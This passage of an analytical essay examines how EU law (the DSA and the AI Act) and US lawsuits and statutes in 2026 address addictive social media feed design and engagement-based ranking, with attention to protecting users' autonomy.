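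Brown discusses a proposal that might help with both problems, which Francis Fukuyama calls "middleware". A user would choose an outside organisation, such as a coalition of universities, to filter or rank what a platform shows her. The platform would lose some of its power, and Alice could pick a service that hid concert advertisements on weekdays. But few people change the settings they have now, and a middleware company funded by advertising would have the same reasons as the platforms to hold people's attention.

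### Do users have a duty to protect their attention?

The philosophers Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro argued in 2021 that people have a duty to be "digital minimalists". They follow Kant in holding that we owe it to ourselves to protect our autonomy, and they think careless phone use endangers it. Someone who doubts that we have duties to ourselves can still accept a duty to be attentive to other people. A father who scrolls while his daughter tells him about her day is failing her, however well the algorithm ranks his feed. Benn and Lazar likewise think that people who fall for manipulators online must take some responsibility for their susceptibility.

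The demands of such a duty depend on what a person is able to do. It is reasonable to ask an adult to set a time limit when she isn't tempted, but less reasonable to expect her to resist eighty videos in a row late at night. A 14-year-old may not be able to do either. One careful user also can't do much about the harms that worry Benn and Lazar, because a company can train its models on everyone else's data.

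A user's duty also doesn't cancel the company's. Employers can't excuse asbestos in a workshop by saying that the workers could have worn masks. Wynn-Williams accuses Meta's leaders of trying to shift the blame for harm onto teenagers, parents and teachers. Even if that is unfair to them, a company can act far more easily than its users can. It can add a stopping point for a hundred million people with one change to its app, whereas each of those people would have to find the right setting alone and then leave it on.

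## Who can be held to account, and under what law?

Under most of the relevant laws, a company's responsibility for its feed depends on what the product does to people and what the company did about it. A court or regulator therefore doesn't usually have to find an employee who wanted one particular woman to stay awake. This approach is close to Graff's argument from negligence. In 2026 regulators and courts began applying such laws to the design of feeds. So far there have been provisional findings in Europe, and two verdicts, which the companies are contesting, and one very large settlement in the United States. Nearly all of these cases concern health or children, so they deal with only part of the complaint about rational autonomy.

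### Four duties in the Digital Services Act

Article 25 is the part of the DSA that comes closest to protecting autonomy. It forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It covers adults as well as children and doesn't require proof of harm to health. It would typically apply to an app that keeps asking for permission to send notifications until the user gives in.

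It is less clear that Article 25 covers ranking. A regulator could argue that the order of the videos is part of the interface. A platform could reply that the article's examples all concern how a company handles users' choices, such as making one option more prominent or making it harder to cancel a service than to join. Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, relied on Article 25 for part of its 2025 fine against X. That part concerned a fairly ordinary way of misleading people, since X had let anyone buy a checkmark that used to mean the company had verified the account.

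Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that their services create. These include the spread of illegal content, threats to elections, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences these risks. A company can break Article 34 by failing to look for a risk, even if nobody can show that the risk harmed anyone. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as changing the recommender system.

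Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. A chronological feed would qualify, as would a list of the most popular videos in the country. Platforms may keep the profiled version as the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Meta had undermined users' choice by switching them back to the profiled feed, and ordered it to make the choice last for Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it would appeal.

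### The cases against TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission argued that by constantly "rewarding" users with new videos, TikTok feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. It also said TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it.

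The Commission considered TikTok's existing safeguards weak because users can easily dismiss the time-management tools and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. TikTok's own test of a prompt to stop, as Kentucky's lawsuit describes it, also suggests that the safeguards are weak. The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of the app, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks (including at night) and adapting the recommender system. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

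The Commission made a similar case against Meta on 10 July. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had not adequately assessed how the same four features affected users' well-being, and its safeguards had not dealt effectively with the risks.

On 6 November the Commission issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, about what its feed recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the system treats repeated watching or liking as "positive signs of interest". If a girl keeps watching weight-loss videos that make her miserable, the system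 treats her watching as interest, the same mistake a feed makes with the man who stops for car crashes and wishes he didn't.

The November case challenges engagement-based ranking itself. Officials told Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, as far as they knew, it was the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere. They had deliberately studied videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such video may be harmless, but the officials said that hundreds or thousands in a row damage people's mental well-being. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents and data. One official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm.

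TikTok already tries to break up such sequences by limiting how many similar videos on certain themes it recommends in a row, which it calls dispersion. The Commission says that dispersion doesn't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. It wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

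TikTok's 2025 risk report makes its safeguards hard to judge. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok acknowledges in the report that repeated exposure to permitted videos may harm people's well-being. But TikTok rates this risk together with others, including dangerous challenges and social comparison, as "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them. To support the lower rating, it cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals can't show whether dispersion, its safeguard against repeated exposure, works, because dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules.

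TikTok may have better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the feed caused his death or that the changes would have prevented it. But if TikTok chose the control group at random, it could measure fairly directly whether the changes worked by comparing what the two groups saw.

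All three findings are preliminary. The companies can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators before it decides. If it confirms a finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's maximum fine would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. TikTok's maximum is unknown because neither it nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes global revenue.

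### Is the legal basis sound?

No article of the DSA bans addictive design or ranking by engagement. A critic can therefore argue that the Commission is using a general risk-management duty to impose design rules that the EU's legislators never passed. The terms "systemic risk" and "effective" are too vague for any company to have worked out from them how many sad videos in a row it could recommend. The Commission also keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which may make its results harder to contest.

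In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Critics could use the proposal too, since a lawyer for TikTok could reasonably ask why Europe needs a new law if the existing one already prohibits the practice.

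The best answer is in the text of the DSA. Article 34 lists harm to mental well-being separately from illegal content, so the videos needn't be illegal, and it requires companies to consider the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 includes adapting those systems as a possible remedy. On this reading, the Commission's claim is that TikTok recognised a risk and chose safeguards that don't work. The Commission isn't banning engagement-based ranking, and TikTok is free to show that other safeguards would work. A new law could still be useful, because it would set one rule for all platforms and the Commission wouldn't have to prove the risk separately each time.

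This answer is stronger for the duty to assess than for the changes the Commission wants. To show that TikTok's assessment was inadequate, the Commission can point to the signs of compulsive use that TikTok left out. To justify a redesign, it would have to show that the harm is serious enough and that less drastic measures would fail. The published experiments on feeds offer limited help, since neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues detected an effect on life satisfaction or well-being. But those studies measured average effects among adults, whereas the Commission is most concerned about minors and vulnerable adults, and an average can easily hide effects on such groups. If the Commission issues a final decision, TikTok can challenge it in the EU's courts.

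### Why the AI Act probably misses ordinary feeds

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, also prohibits some AI manipulation outright. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A system falls under the ban only if it meets every condition below.

| Condition | Does an ordinary feed meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is an AI system | Yes, if it uses a trained ranking model; the act's definition mentions recommendations |
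| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful, since users see the videos and ranking them isn't in itself a deception |
| Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially | Possibly; an effect is enough |
| It does so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Hard to show for most users |
| This leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made | Plausible, but needs a comparison with another feed |
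| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Unlikely for a lost evening; possible for someone with an eating disorder |

The word "purposefully" seems to raise the problem of finding an intention again. The Commission's guidelines partly avoid it by accepting that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to. A planner that had learned to change its users' preferences might then qualify. A model that only predicts who will watch what is much less likely to, and the act's introductory text adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, shouldn't count as manipulative in themselves.

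The condition about informed decisions also fits overuse badly, because someone can know exactly how a feed works and still fail to stop.

Article 5(1)(b) of the act forbids AI systems that cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It might protect a teenager with an eating disorder. The lonely man would have to argue that loneliness is a "social situation", but the act's examples, such as extreme poverty or belonging to a minority, suggest a narrower meaning.

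### How American plaintiffs sue over a feed

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online company as the publisher of what other people post, an obstacle the Commission doesn't face. A teenager who sued Instagram because a stranger's video had harmed her would probably lose before trial. Plaintiffs therefore sue over the product, arguing that the company designed it negligently or misled the public about its safety.

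Parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash sued Snap, arguing that a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. In 2021, a federal appeals court let the case proceed because Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything that users posted. The same reasoning applies fairly well to autoplay and nighttime notifications, which a company can switch off without looking at any videos.

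The product-design argument works less well for ranking. Critics of these lawsuits can point out that people wouldn't keep scrolling through an empty feed, so a complaint about the feed is partly a complaint about its content. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, a writer for the libertarian magazine Reason, argues in *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) that calling such claims "product design" could weaken Section 230 and lead to changes that compromise everyone's speech and privacy. The privacy worry is realistic, because a platform can't treat children differently without finding out who is a child, and that may mean checking adults too.

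Companies can also argue that choosing what to show is speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted this for feeds that reflect a platform's own standards about content, but expressly left open whether it applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. Describing ranking as editorial judgement rather than neutral software strengthens a company's free speech claim but weakens its claim to Section 230 protection. Later in 2024, a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and that Section 230 therefore didn't protect them, though other courts have disagreed.

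### Three American cases in 2026

| | Los Angeles | New Mexico | Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | A 20-year-old woman | The state | 29 states, with four going to trial first |
| Defendants at trial | Meta and YouTube | Meta | Meta |
| Main claims | Negligence | Unfair practices and public nuisance | Consumer protection and children's privacy |
| Outcome | Verdict for the woman, March | Verdict in March, order in August | Settlement, 26 August |
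| Money | $6 million | $942 million | Up to $17 billion over ten years |
| Status | Both companies have appealed | Meta said it would appeal | The judge has approved the settlement |

The woman in the Los Angeles case, identified in court as Kaley, said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health problems. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. YouTube replied that it isn't a social media platform. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and found that their negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

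In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and in July both companies appealed. The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. It is weaker as evidence about feeds in general, because the jury considered one person's case, and "a substantial factor" need not be the main cause. The jury also did not have to determine how much of the harm came from ranking and how much from autoplay or anything else.

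New Mexico accused Meta of making false statements about safety while knowing that its products facilitated the sexual exploitation of children. The state's Department of Justice also objected to the design of the feed, claiming that recommendation systems had steered children's accounts towards sexually explicit material and predatory adults. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

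Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided whether the platforms were a public nuisance, a claim that lets a state seek compensation and an end to continuing harm. He compared Facebook and Instagram to factories, with psychological harm to children as their pollution. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million to treat young people. He rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the state had complained about the platforms' design, not about other people's posts.

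Meta has to pay $567 million, but Biedscheid did not order it to change its ranking. His order grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms" (quoted in rawveg, *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, 2026). ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports his reasoning that Meta's competitors also use autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations, so restricting only Meta's would harm the company. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that he also thought an order to change the algorithms could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment.

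Biedscheid ordered Meta to hide like counts, show warnings and limit use to 90 hours a month for users under 18. That is three hours a day, which many teenagers would never reach. The measures cover only children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them.

### The settlement that ended the August trial

The Oakland trial began on 18 August in a federal court. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first with claims that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws, and all 29 states alleged that it had illegally collected data from children under 13. Bansal (2026) explained in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* that the jury's role was only advisory and that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, would make the final ruling. Meta settled after eight days, before she ruled. The deal also covered claims by other states, bringing the total to 47.

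Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts told Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, was unlikely, if not impossible. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue a year. The required changes may therefore matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these terms, among others, for users under 18:

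- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block on use from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
- no displayed counts of likes
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This partly resolves Biedscheid's concern, since Meta must accept the stricter limits only if its competitors agree to similar terms. According to CyberInsider, most of the terms bind Meta for ten years, but the time limit and night block initially apply for only five.

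Meta said it wanted to set a new standard for the industry. Virginia's attorney general said the company had "intentionally deceived the public", but because of the settlement, no court will decide whether that was true in this case. The settlement also doesn't resolve the claims of parents and school districts, who are still suing Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok. Lawyers told The Information that the deal probably won't help Meta much in those cases (*Meta's Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms*).

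### Laws about feeds and rights to opt out

Some American states have regulated ranking by statute. New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that bar companies from giving an "addictive feed" to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed roughly as one that selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device. A feed can meet this definition without proof that it is addictive. The definition also doesn't depend on the content of posts, which should help the laws survive a free-speech challenge. It covers even a harmless feed of chess lessons if the platform chose them based on the child's viewing history.

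New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules, which she published in draft in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the law's main restriction on feeds, partly because NetChoice hadn't shown that all such feeds are expressive, but it blocked a requirement to offer children a setting that hides like counts. A company could still show in a later case that its own ranking expresses its views.

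Since December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. A proposal there would also give users a right to opt out of algorithms. Like Article 38 of the DSA, such a right could help adults while leaving them to choose what to watch. Its effect would depend heavily on the default, since few users change their settings. An opt-out that expires whenever the app restarts would help even fewer.

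The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act would approach the problem through consumer law. On 9 November 2026, Isola still described it as forthcoming and said it may require companies to give people effective controls to switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Such a requirement would be a more direct basis for action than Articles 34 and 35, because users could turn autoplay off without the Commission first having to show a systemic risk.

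### Do these laws protect adults' reasoning?

Legislators have practical reasons for concentrating on children. Most people accept that a 14-year-old needs more protection than an adult, and American courts give states more room to restrict what children see. Health is also easier to discuss in court than autonomy, because doctors can testify about depression, but there is no agreed test for whether someone governs her life by reasons she endorses.

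But health law protects reasoning only when poor reasoning makes someone ill. Alice, who gave up her French evenings after a series of advertisements, and the X users whose opinions shifted when they switched on the ranked feed may all be healthy. If the feed had changed those users' minds by showing them so much anger that they stopped weighing evidence, none of the American cases would cover it. Article 34 of the DSA lists risks to civic discourse, so the Commission could in principle investigate such an effect, but its three findings on feed design concern well-being.

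Protections for children can help adults by accident. If TikTok removed infinite scroll for everyone in Europe because of its effect on minors, adults would get their stopping points back too. Better age checks make this less likely, since a company that knows who is under 18 can change only their feeds, as in the Meta settlement.

A fair objection to stronger rules for adults is that they would be paternalistic. An adult who enjoys three hours of videos shouldn't need a regulator's permission, and a compulsory limit meant to protect her judgement would override it. The objection is weaker against measures that help people carry out their own decisions, such as the optional time limits in the digital addiction experiment, which most people who were offered them chose to set.

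The Commission's similar demand that TikTok rely on what users explicitly say they want wouldn't help everyone. The lonely man would probably say he loves cookery videos and get the same feed as before. He might do better with a night block like the one in the settlement, which a teenager can't lift without a parent. A version for adults would be a limit they set in the morning and can't cancel at midnight, but no law now in force clearly requires platforms to offer one.
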